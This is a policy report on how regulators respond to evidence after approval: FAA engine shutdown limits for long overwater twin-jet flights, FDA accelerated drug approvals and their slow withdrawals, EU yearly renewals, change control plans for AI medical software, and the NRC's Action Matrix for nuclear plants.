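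Such causes have shut down every engine on an airliner in flight. In 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with half the fuel it needed because of a unit conversion error, and the captain glided it to a disused air base. In 2001 another twin ran out of fuel over the Atlantic because its crew did not know about a leak, and it also landed without power. Extra engines would not have helped in either case. In May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost all three engines near Miami after mechanics had fitted oil-system parts to each one without the rubber seals. The crew restarted one and landed.

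The maintenance rules are meant to keep one person's mistake from reaching both engines. An airline may not normally work on the same critical system of both engines during a single maintenance visit. If it cannot avoid this, it must either use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person supervise, and someone must then test the work. Airlines must also track oil consumption and engine condition for signs of trouble. The 2007 rule requires new designs to warn the crew about low fuel while enough remains to reach a diversion airport.

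### What happens above the limit

When a fleet exceeds its target rate, the aircraft and engine manufacturers must tell airlines how to bring the rate down, and the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. The fleet does not automatically lose its permission. But if the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that may require repairs or withdraw the ETOPS approval.

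The FAA has deliberately left vague what it will do when a world fleet exceeds its rate. Its 2003 draft of the regulation included a paragraph on this, but the FAA dropped it from the final version on the ground that it already had the discretion to act. It also allowed itself to approve a combination whose rate is slightly too high, without setting any penalty. The pilots' union had asked how far above the target a rate could go and what would follow. The final rule sets a rate at which an airline must review its whole ETOPS programme, but no rate at which it must stop flying.

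Airlines had pressed for this leniency, and they had a good statistical argument. An airline with ten twins, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 73,000 engine hours a year, so a single shutdown raises its rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours and keeps it above the 0.01 limit for the next twelve months. An airline with 100 such aircraft can have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit. Even if the engines are twice as reliable as the target, chance will put the small airline over the limit in about 31% of years, compared with about 3% for the large one. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's approval "solely because of a high IFSD [in-flight shutdown] rate". It would first look for a common cause, and could then shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the approval until the airline had dealt with that cause.

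Airlines also argued over what counted as a shutdown. The FAA decided to include cases where a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on again, even if it then runs normally. It excluded cases where an engine relights automatically, or keeps turning but fails to produce the thrust the pilot wants. The last exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, since a crew far from land needs thrust, but it matched how the agency had always counted shutdowns.

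### The Boeing 777 and approval without a record

The requirement for service experience was a serious commercial problem for the 777, a large twin that Boeing designed for long ocean routes. Airlines could fly its three- and four-engine rivals across the Pacific from the day of delivery, while a 777 would have needed about two years of service to qualify for 180-minute approval. Boeing asked the FAA to grant that approval before the aircraft had carried any paying passengers.

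Pilots, passenger groups and Airbus, which was selling a four-engine competitor, objected. Richard Livingston, a former FAA official who chaired an airline passengers' association, said that "no amount of testing can take the place of real life". As a compromise, one respondent to the FAA's consultation proposed allowing 120 minutes at first, then 180 minutes after 20,000 engine hours for engines derived from existing designs or 50,000 for new ones.

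The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) instead set five requirements to substitute for experience. Boeing had to design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns, where earlier rules had only required an aircraft to survive one. It had to remove the known causes of shutdowns on its previous aircraft and prove the fixes in tests, which included running an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and flying a complete aircraft 1,000 times as an airline would. The FAA chose 3,000 because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared within that many flights. The failures during testing had to resemble, in number and kind, those on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval. Boeing also had to fix every relevant problem before approval and report any that appeared later.

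One critic replied that no test programme could show statistically that an engine met the ETOPS target, and the FAA agreed. Being 95% confident that a rate is below 0.02 takes about 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown, so each of the 1,000 test flights would have had to last 75 hours. The agency left the target rate out of the conditions and relied on engineers to judge each failure and its repair. It cited the Airbus A320, whose rate four months after entering service was 0.14, seven times the 180-minute limit. Only two engines had shut down in two years, and the rate looked high because few aircraft were flying. The FAA concluded that the engines had been reliable from the start, which may have been right, though two shutdowns are limited evidence.

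Norris reported in *Flight International* in May 1995 that European regulators would allow the same aircraft no more than 120 minutes at first, and wanted 50,000 engine hours before allowing 180 minutes for the version with General Electric engines. The FAA granted 180 minutes that month for the version with Pratt & Whitney engines. United Airlines, the first customer, then kept to 120 minutes for a few months to satisfy its pilots, so the first passengers flew under a limit close to the compromise that the FAA had rejected.

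The 777's later record supports the FAA's decision. In March 2003 a United 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. But the approval process had been unusually demanding, taking 120,000 hours of FAA staff time, about three times as much as for any other aircraft. The 777's success is therefore weaker evidence for early approval after less thorough testing.

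### The record, and a permission cut back

Before 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve. By 2007, the rate was 0.01 or lower. ETOPS traffic grew from fewer than 1,000 flights a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. DeSantis found that, up to 2013, no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address.

The scheme probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Airline staff at a 1991 seminar estimated that a shutdown cost $850,000 on average, while an industry study put the average annual profit on an aircraft at about $639,000. Airlines therefore had a strong financial reason to prevent shutdowns, and some adopted ETOPS maintenance on four-engine jets that did not need it.

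The shutdown rate also doesn't measure hazards outside the engines. Boeing's 787 entered service in 2011 with 180-minute approval. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two 787s within nine days of each other. One of the planes had flown only 169 hours. Regulators grounded all fifty 787s then in service.

In April 2018, the FAA reduced the limit for 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140, the clearest case of a permission cut back for poor engine results. Compressor blades in these engines had been cracking. If one engine failed, the pilots would have to run the other at high thrust for hours, and vibration at that setting could crack its blades too. The first failure would have made a second more likely, a risk left out of the calculation that treats engine failures as independent. The FAA acted on this finding without waiting for the fleet's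 engine failure rate to cross a limit. It helped that the agency could shorten the permission without grounding the aircraft, since airlines could keep flying them on other routes while Rolls-Royce redesigned the blades.

Regulators could learn this much from engines because single shutdowns are far more common than the loss of both engines. At the 180-minute target, a fleet would have about 16,700 single shutdowns for every double failure from independent causes. Anyone designing an aviation-style regulator for AI would struggle to match that ratio. A world fleet running millions of hours a year produces enough shutdowns to reveal a trend. American airlines must also report each ETOPS shutdown to the regulator within 96 hours, and manufacturers must report shutdowns and the resulting rate for the whole world fleet.

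## Drugs approved on condition of later trials

Airlines produce evidence about engines by flying, and the FAA can see a fleet's record within a year or two. It can take much longer to learn whether a new cancer drug extends patients' lives. In 1992, after AIDS activists protested against slow drug approvals, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious conditions. A drug can qualify if it improves a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, that the agency considers "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

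The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 of these approvals through June 2025. Each covers one use of a drug, known as an indication, so a drug for several cancers can have several approvals at different stages.

If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval into a regular one. If the trial fails, the law allows the agency to withdraw the approval but does not require it to. The arrangement therefore has a measure and a trigger, but the FDA still chooses the response. The default favours the company, because the drug stays on sale until someone withdraws it.

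### How the FDA withdraws an approval

Until the end of 2022, the head of the FDA's drug centre began withdrawing a drug's approval by sending the company a notice. *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the steps that followed. The company had 15 days to ask for a hearing and another 30 to submit its data. A panel of outside experts gave advice at the hearing, and then the agency's leaders decided. The FDA had no deadline for holding the hearing or reaching a decision.

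Congress changed the withdrawal procedure in December 2022. The company can now appeal in writing and meet with the FDA's commissioner, or with a deputy who had no part in the proposal to withdraw approval. The public can comment on the proposal. The FDA has to convene an expert panel only if the company asks for one and no panel has already considered the question. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) notes that the law still sets no timetable for these steps.

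The reform probably matters more at the start of the process. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. A company that can't yet sell the drug has a strong reason to recruit patients quickly, and it loses much of that reason once the drug is approved. Companies must also report on their progress every six months.

### Makena

Makena, a weekly hormone injection, shows how slowly the old procedure could work. The FDA approved it in February 2011 for pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. In the trial behind the approval, 36.3% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on a placebo. The length of the pregnancy was a stand-in for the babies' health, and the trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier.

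The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, ran from November 2009 to its last patient visit in October 2018. American obstetricians' organisations had recommended the treatment before the FDA approved it, which made it hard to recruit American women for a trial in which they might get a placebo. Only 391 of the 1,708 participants were in the United States, and most of the others were in Russia and Ukraine. The trial was due in 2016, but the deadline was moved back by two years. *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the company AMAG meanwhile bought the drug for $675 million and sold more than $1 billion of it.

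Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020), in *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*, found almost no difference between the drug and the placebo.

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo | What the planners had expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% | A fall from 30% to 21% |
| Death or serious illness of the newborn | 5.6% | 5.0% | A fall from 17% to 11% |

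The company argued that the trial had enrolled women at too little risk to reveal a benefit. The complaint was reasonable, because so few women in the placebo group gave birth early that the trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting a 30% cut in early births, rather than the 98% its planners had expected. But if the drug worked, the results of even a trial that was too small should have favoured it, and these barely did. The 95% confidence interval for the risk of early birth on the drug, relative to placebo, ran from 0.71 to 1.26. That range just excludes a 30% cut, which would be a ratio of 0.70, but it allows for a smaller benefit or a small harm.

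In October 2019 the FDA asked an expert panel to choose between withdrawing Makena, keeping it while its maker, AMAG, ran another trial, and keeping it with no new trial. The panel voted nine to seven for withdrawal. AMAG noted that five of the six practising obstetricians had voted to keep the drug. *Preterm births* (Mahase, 2019) reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists warned that removing it could be a mistake. Obstetricians had no other approved drug to offer women at risk of preterm birth.

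The drug centre waited almost another year, until October 2020, to propose withdrawing the drug. The company asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant the request and fourteen more to hold the hearing, while the two sides disputed documents and suggested what expertise the panel should have. In October 2022 the new panel voted 15–0 that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to babies. It then voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug was effective, and 14–1 against leaving it on the market during another trial. Ten of the panel's sixteen members were practising obstetricians. The main evidence was the same as in 2019, but the panel was different and had heard the company's explanations tested at length.

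One of those explanations was that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on the market. The patients' representative on the panel replied that if doctors could prescribe the drug, she would find a way to get it rather than risk a placebo in a trial. The company also cited earlier cases in which the FDA had left drugs on sale after failed trials. One was midodrine, a drug for low blood pressure. The agency proposed withdrawing it in 2010 but backed down when patients and doctors objected.

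The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew Makena in April 2023, effective immediately. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, reports that they refused the company's request for time to wind down sales. More than four years had passed since AMAG announced that the later trial had failed. In the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), the drug centre conceded that it would not have approved Makena if it had had the results of both trials in 2011. Evidence that would have prevented approval was therefore not enough to get the drug withdrawn quickly once women were taking it.

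Doctors cut back on the treatment before the decision. Witten cites the company's estimate that use had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication. This reduced the harm from the delay, but many women were still taking a drug with known risks, including blood clots, and no demonstrated benefit.

### Avastin, Pepaxto and Aduhelm

The FDA had moved faster against Avastin, a cancer drug made by Genentech. It approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, after a trial in which the drug delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months. Two later trials found delays of only about one to three months, and none of the three trials showed that patients lived longer. The agency proposed withdrawing this approval in December 2010. An expert panel voted 6–0 for withdrawal in June 2011, and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed that November.

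Avastin's confirmatory trials showed a much smaller benefit on the stand-in measure than the original trial had. Nobody had specified in 2008 how many months of benefit would be enough, so the two sides spent the hearing arguing about it. European regulators looked at similar data and kept the drug approved for breast cancer in combination with one form of chemotherapy.

Avastin's other approved uses also helped the FDA. The agency could remove breast cancer from the label while the drug stayed on sale for bowel and lung cancer, and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. The FAA had the same advantage when it cut back the Boeing 787's permission. Makena had only one approved use, so withdrawing that approval meant taking the drug off the market.

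The FDA first used its new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It approved Pepaxto in February 2021 on the results of 97 patients in a study with no comparison group. By May, a trial of 495 patients had found no improvement in the time before the disease worsened. Median survival was also about five months shorter on Pepaxto than on a rival treatment, though the difference could have been due to chance. The maker, Oncopeptides, reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group and concluded that the trial had succeeded. The reclassification violated the analysis plan the company had agreed with the FDA beforehand, so the agency could reject the new result without arguing about which method was better.

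| Drug | Confirmatory results | FDA proposes withdrawal | Approval ends | Time from proposal to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer) | 2008–2009 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
| Makena | March 2019 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Pepaxto | May 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |

Pepaxto's withdrawal was the quickest of the three when measured from the FDA's proposal. But the drug kept its approval for 33 months after the bad results, because the agency took more than two years to make the proposal. Oncopeptides caused some of that delay. It asked the FDA in October 2021 to withdraw the approval, then changed its mind in January 2022. The reform shortened the last stage of the process, but the FDA still decides when that stage begins.

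Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, never reached that stage. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Only one of its two main trials had been favourable, and none of the agency's outside experts had accepted that trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Three of them resigned in protest at the approval. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted payment largely to patients in clinical trials, and sales, already small, never recovered. Biogen abandoned both the drug and the confirmatory trial in 2024. An insurer can therefore enforce a demand for evidence when the regulator has allowed nine years for it. Some insurers go further and tie a drug's price to patients' results.

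### How often the trials confirm a benefit

These four drugs are unusual because they caused public disputes. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) gives a wider view. The study used public FDA data to identify all 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. It looked at the 46 approved by the end of 2017, each of which had had more than five years to produce results. It counted a benefit only if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

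By that standard, 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a benefit, 19 had not, and 7 had no results yet. Even if all seven succeeded, the share would rise only to 59%. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine received it without being shown to help patients live longer or better. Ten indications had left the market, and seven were still waiting after a median of 6.3 years.

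The researchers also examined all 48 conversions in the wider group. The FDA relied on longer survival in 19 of them, on the time before the cancer grew or spread (itself a stand-in measure) in 21, and on tumour shrinkage in seven. One drug received regular approval despite a negative trial. Edward Cliff, one of the researchers, warns in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the agency gives up much of its leverage at conversion, because getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug then becomes harder.

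The time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period Liu and colleagues studied. Part of this fall must come from the way they counted, since a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to leave the market by early 2024. But the FDA's cancer office had also become more active. Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counts 20 indications that companies gave up voluntarily from December 2020 onwards, nearly all of them for cancer drugs under review by that office. The FDA had used its formal power to withdraw approval only three times by early 2024, but companies knew it could, and most preferred to withdraw voluntarily.

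A newer study, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), followed 90 cancer indications approved over a slightly different period, from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had accepted the benefit as confirmed for 51, 16 had left the market, and 23 were still awaiting confirmation. The share of confirmed drugs looks higher than in the earlier study mainly because the FDA counts delays in tumour growth as a benefit.

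These studies cover only drugs approved on condition of later trials. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study that found that most FDA approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses based on stand-in measures. If the FDA enforces confirmatory trials more strictly, companies will have more reason to seek regular approval on the same kind of evidence.

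### The case for early access

The main argument for accepting weaker evidence at first is that patients who die while a trial is running cannot benefit from its results. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access added about 76,000 years of life among Medicare patients between 2012 and 2022, compared with waiting for regular approval. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, including two for nivolumab and pembrolizumab, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours.

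A defender of the system could reply that nobody knew in advance which three drugs would do so much good, so the FDA had to approve many to get them. But more than half of the roughly 179,000 patients received a drug for a use in which it had not been shown to prolong life, and Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to estimate who took which drug for which cancer from one private insurer's records. All of this spending would have been hard to avoid when the drugs were approved, but faster trials would have reduced it.

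Drug companies view accelerated approval more favourably. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients' outcomes in ordinary practice and found better results for most of the accelerated drugs it studied than for existing treatments. Three of its four authors work for Genentech, which sells such drugs, and patients who get a new drug early may differ from those who do not. The paper's suggestion that regulators accept more evidence of this kind for rare diseases is easier to defend, because some diseases have too few patients for a large trial.

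A missing survival result does not prove that a drug fails. In slow-growing cancers, patients may live for years and take several other drugs after the trial, which can hide the trial drug's effect on survival. Cliff recommends measuring quality of life in those cases. A trial can also run late because the disease is rare or because patients do not want a placebo, as happened with Makena.

A delay in finishing a confirmatory trial is still a mild warning that the drug may have a smaller benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished these trials sooner when the drug turned out to have a larger benefit. They also finished sooner when they had started the trial before approval, which supports the rule Congress adopted in 2022. However, companies may start early with the drugs they trust most. In the meantime, doctors can respond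 to bad results themselves. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes research in which prescriptions for several cancer drugs fell after a negative trial.

### Europe's yearly renewal

The European Union has tried to solve the problem of delay by giving some approvals an expiry date. Since 2006 it has offered a conditional marketing authorisation, which lasts one year. To renew it, a company must apply six months before the authorisation expires and report on the studies it still has to complete. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews the balance of benefits and risks, and the European Commission decides whether to renew.

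In practice, this reverses the American default only weakly. A company that does nothing loses its authorisation, but if it applies for renewal on time, the authorisation remains valid while the Commission considers the application. A company with late or disappointing results can therefore keep its drug on the market by applying on time, and regulators must still actively decide to remove it.

The EMA's review of the scheme's first ten years found that the EU had granted 30 conditional authorisations by the middle of 2016. It had converted 11 into standard authorisations, after an average of four years, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The other 17 were still conditional. The EU had not revoked or suspended any, although yearly renewals must have come up dozens of times. This could mean that the agency had chosen good drugs, but it is not evidence that the yearly deadline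 removed bad ones.

Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how long renewals can continue. The EU authorised it in 2014. A trial missed its main goal in 2015, and regulators renewed the authorisation on condition that the company run another. That trial missed its main goal in 2022. The EMA's experts recommended against renewal in September 2023, but the Commission, under pressure from patients' families, asked them to reconsider. The authorisation ended in March 2025.

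Two drugs that failed in both the United States and Europe allow a rough comparison of how quickly each market removes such drugs. GSK agreed to withdraw its myeloma drug Blenrep from the American market in November 2022, within weeks of a failed trial, while the European authorisation lasted until early 2024. Europe was faster with Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease. The European Commission revoked its authorisation in August 2024, though a court briefly suspended that decision. In the United States, the maker withdrew the drug in September 2025, when the FDA asked it to. Europe removed Ocaliva through a special review rather than by refusing a yearly renewal.

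These cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the yearly deadline alone has little effect on how soon a failed drug leaves the market. A stricter version would let the authorisation lapse unless the company had reached a stated stage of the trial, such as enrolling half the patients. That would make delay costly to the company, but patients would also lose some good drugs because their trials recruited slowly.

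### Agreeing on software updates in advance

A drug stays the same after approval, but the maker of AI software that reads medical scans may want to retrain it every few months. A significant change to a medical device normally requires new permission from the FDA. Rost (2026) reports in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by early 2025. Reviewing every update separately would therefore be a heavy burden.

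The 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval also gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan". The agency had accepted an early version in 2020, for software that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart. In guidance issued in December 2024 and reissued with small changes in August 2025, the FDA asks makers to describe the updates they intend to make, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without applying again. Other significant changes still need a new application.

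Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated version finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy ones. Hospitals get the update that week if it passes and keep the old version if it fails.

The company can't release the update until it finishes the test, so it has a much stronger incentive to test promptly than it would under accelerated approval. There, the company is already selling the drug, and the later trial can only lead to the approval being withdrawn. An "FDA for AI" could also require the test first, at least for changes small enough to test beforehand.

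However, the company runs the tests itself and may run them many times. If each version that falls short of the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, a company that tries ten such versions has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A plan can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or requiring new test scans for each one.

Software can also get worse without any update. Hospitals buy new equipment and treat different patients, so a model that worked well on last year's cases may be less accurate on this year's. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates a model that predicts patients' risk. Over twelve months, the model remained equally good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but the average error in its stated probabilities rose from 2 percentage points to 12, which a company that checked only the ranking would have missed.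 Chakraborty complains that the FDA's guidance has not specified how to measure safety over time, and proposes fixed limits on this kind of error. Exceeding them would prompt human review or retraining.

The FDA has recognised the gap but not yet closed it. In September 2025 it asked the public how companies should detect and respond to declining performance in AI devices already in use. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors, so more of these products can reach hospitals without its review. Companies have no change control plan to follow for products the FDA doesn't review.

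## American nuclear plants: set responses with recorded departures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, publishes most of its responses in advance, whereas the FDA decides how to respond only after a confirmatory trial has failed. Under the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, in use since April 2000, each result from a plant gets a colour, and a table called the Action Matrix sets out what the agency will do about each combination of colours. Staff may depart from the table only if their most senior official signs a written explanation, which the NRC then publishes.

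### From grades to colours

Under the previous system, NRC managers graded each plant in a few broad areas such as maintenance. Michael King, who heads the agency's staff, writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a paper to the commissioners, that people viewed the grades as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency. Poor grades also led to little action. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaign group, sat on the panel that evaluated the new system's pilot. Its *Reactor Oversight Process* points out that the NRC graded plants only about once every two years, and that the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the old system's last ten years on a "watch list" of poor performers.

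The new process relies on two kinds of evidence. Plant owners calculate nearly twenty performance indicators and report them every quarter, and the NRC checks the figures. Its inspectors also look for failures by the owner and rate how serious each one is. For reactor equipment, they usually estimate how much the failure added to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. A finding is Green if the failure added less than one in a million, White from one in a million, Yellow from one in 100,000 and Red from one in 10,000. Inspectors use other scales for security, radiation protection and emergency planning.

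### Four shutdowns in a year

One indicator covers unplanned shutdowns, called scrams. The owner multiplies the number of scrams in the past four quarters by 7,000 and divides by the hours the reactor ran. A reactor that is available 80% of the time runs for about 7,000 hours a year. A result of up to 3 is Green, above 3 is White, above 6 is Yellow and above 25 is Red.

Suppose a reactor ran for 8,000 hours. Three scrams give a rate of 2.6, which is Green, and a fourth raises it to 3.5, which is White. Seven scrams would make it Yellow, and 29 would make it Red. If the reactor ran for fewer than 2,400 hours, the owner reports no rate, so that one bad month can't determine the colour.

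The indicator seldom raises a false alarm, but it can easily miss a decline. If a plant averages one scram a year and scrams are independent, it will have four or more in about 2% of years. If its true rate triples, it will still have fewer than four in about 65% of years.

The owner submits the figures about three weeks after the quarter ends. A White result moves the plant from Column 1 of the matrix to Column 2. The owner must then find and correct the cause of the scrams, and pay for NRC inspectors to visit and check its analysis. The owner can't avoid the visit by waiting for old scrams to drop out of the count. Under the NRC's manual chapter *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), if the indicator returns to Green before the inspection is complete, staff open a substitute White finding that keeps the plant in Column 2.

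The table gives the matrix as it has stood since May 2026.

| Column | Results | Main NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green, apart from White problems the owner found itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or more other Whites | Inspection of the owner's analysis and repairs |
| 3 | One Yellow | Wider inspection, and a meeting between the NRC's regional head and the plant's senior managers |
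| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Broad inspection of the plant and its safety culture, a letter listing what the owner must fix, and normally a meeting with the commissioners within six months |
| 5 | Performance that the NRC judges unacceptable | Order to shut down |

The matrix binds staff much more tightly on inspections than on closing a plant. In Column 4, the letter is the only regulatory action staff must take, though they should consider a shutdown order. Column 5 has no numerical trigger, so no number of scrams can close a reactor automatically. The NRC must conclude that it lacks "reasonable assurance" that the owner can or will protect the public, and it has never put a plant in that column.

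Extra inspections can still be a heavy burden. In September 2015 the NRC moved the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to Column 4. About six weeks later its owner, Entergy, announced that it would close the plant, citing poor market conditions and rising costs.

### Who can depart from the matrix

To depart from the matrix, staff in an NRC regional office first write a memorandum describing the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the response they want instead, and their reasons. The director of the office that oversees reactors must agree, and then the executive director for operations, who heads the agency's staff, must approve. The executive director informs the commissioners, and the NRC sends the signed memorandum to the plant's owner and publishes it. Staff must also examine why the matrix did not fit the case and whether to change it.

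The NRC's public list, *ROP Action Matrix Deviations*, contains 23 departures between August 2002 and February 2015, and none from then until its last update in March 2021. Seventeen increased oversight and six reduced it. The seventeen involved only nine sites, because the NRC often renewed a departure from year to year. Indian Point, near New York City, accounted for six of the seventeen, several of them over contaminated groundwater and unreliable warning sirens.

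The NRC gave Monticello, a plant in Minnesota, less oversight than its rules called for. A Yellow finding had put the plant in Column 3 in the second quarter of 2013, and inspectors closed that finding in December 2014 after a satisfactory inspection. In the same quarter the plant received a new finding, worse than Green, about security. Under the rules of the time, this counted as a repeated problem and moved the plant to Column 4. The regional staff saw no evidence of problems across the plant and thought the Column 4 response excessive. On 27 February 2015 the executive director agreed to treat Monticello as a Column 2 plant. The NRC still inspected the security problem, and added a review of safety culture that Column 2 did not require.

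A departure can also correct for a faulty measure. In 2006 the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a Red indicator for the availability of an emergency cooling system, but a closer analysis put the risk at Green. The executive director let staff respond as if the plant were in Column 1.

The NRC mostly used its override to be stricter with plants, even though pressure from industry might be expected to push it towards leniency. Having to publish signed reasons may have discouraged lenient departures. But the ratings that feed the matrix leave plenty of room for judgement, and inspectors can soften a response by giving a problem a lower rating, which leaves no departure to record. King reports that the NRC's regions once differed widely in how many Green findings they issued, with the gap peaking in 2013.

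Some departures led to better rules. Between 2003 and 2005 the NRC used several departures to keep a close watch on plants that had officially recovered. It then changed the manual to let regional offices continue some extra oversight for a year without a departure, and has since extended the period to two years.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole in the lid of its pressure vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, had held back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The plant's indicators had been Green. One of them measured coolant leaks, but this leak was too slow to change its colour.

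The matrix also played no part in the most important decision. In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection by the end of December, but then agreed to let it run until the middle of February. The NRC's inspector general later found that they had done so largely to spare the owner, FirstEnergy, the cost of an early shutdown, though the agency's chairman disputed this. Promising a response in advance is meant to help regulators resist this kind of pressure, but the NRC had made no such promise for evidence of this sort.

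The NRC issued a Red finding after the discovery and kept the plant under special oversight for about three years. FirstEnergy paid $28 million in 2006 to settle a criminal case over misleading statements to the agency. The NRC ordered closer inspections of reactor lids across the industry, and in 2006 it gave safety culture a larger role in its oversight process. Plants with serious findings must now examine whether their safety culture contributed to the problem. Inspectors also label findings by underlying cause, such as human error or a failure to fix known problems. When enough findings at a plant have the same kind of cause within a year, the NRC calls this a "cross-cutting theme".

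### Whether the ratings predict trouble

These themes appear to give useful early warning. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025), written when Gavrilas headed the NRC's staff, cites an agency review in which plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as plants without one to drop out of Column 1 afterwards. They were also nearly twice as likely to have a "precursor" within the next year, meaning an event or fault that brings a plant measurably closer to core damage.

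The NRC had already made themes much rarer. In 2015 it raised the threshold from four findings with the same specific cause to six. Gavrilas reports that over the following decade plants crossed the new threshold six times and a separate threshold, based on broader categories of cause, twelve times. The old threshold would have produced 89 themes. About half of those would have lasted only one assessment period, so some were probably noise, but the agency also gave up many warnings that might have been real.

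The colours often come too late to serve as a warning. Gavrilas's staff reviewed 84 findings worse than Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% were found when a fault became apparent on its own, when inspectors followed up an event or a report from the owner, or when inspectors based at the plant sampled how it handled known problems. The rest came from inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation safety.

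Critics also object that nearly every plant now scores Green, which was less true at first. By 2006, according to Congress's auditors, 79 of the 103 operating reactors had at some point been under increased oversight. But only two plants have moved to Column 3 since 2016. King found that the average yearly number of indicators worse than Green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in the previous fifteen years. Every indicator that turned White or worse in the later period concerned sudden disturbances to a plant's operation, such as scrams. The other indicators stayed Green at every plant for ten years, so they could not distinguish a good plant from a mediocre one.

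One explanation is that the plants got safer, and King has evidence for this that does not depend on the colours. Annual precursors have fallen by about 60% since 2000, under fairly constant criteria. Scrams since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. But the NRC set the White limit for scrams in the 1990s to identify plants that performed unusually badly, and it has not tightened the limit as the industry has improved. A plant with three scrams a year is still rated Green, even though it is now further behind its peers than it would have been in 2000.

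### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Congress told the NRC to make its inspections more efficient. President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025 went further and directed the agency to revise its oversight process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The commissioners approved changes to the matrix in January 2026 and cuts to inspections in March.

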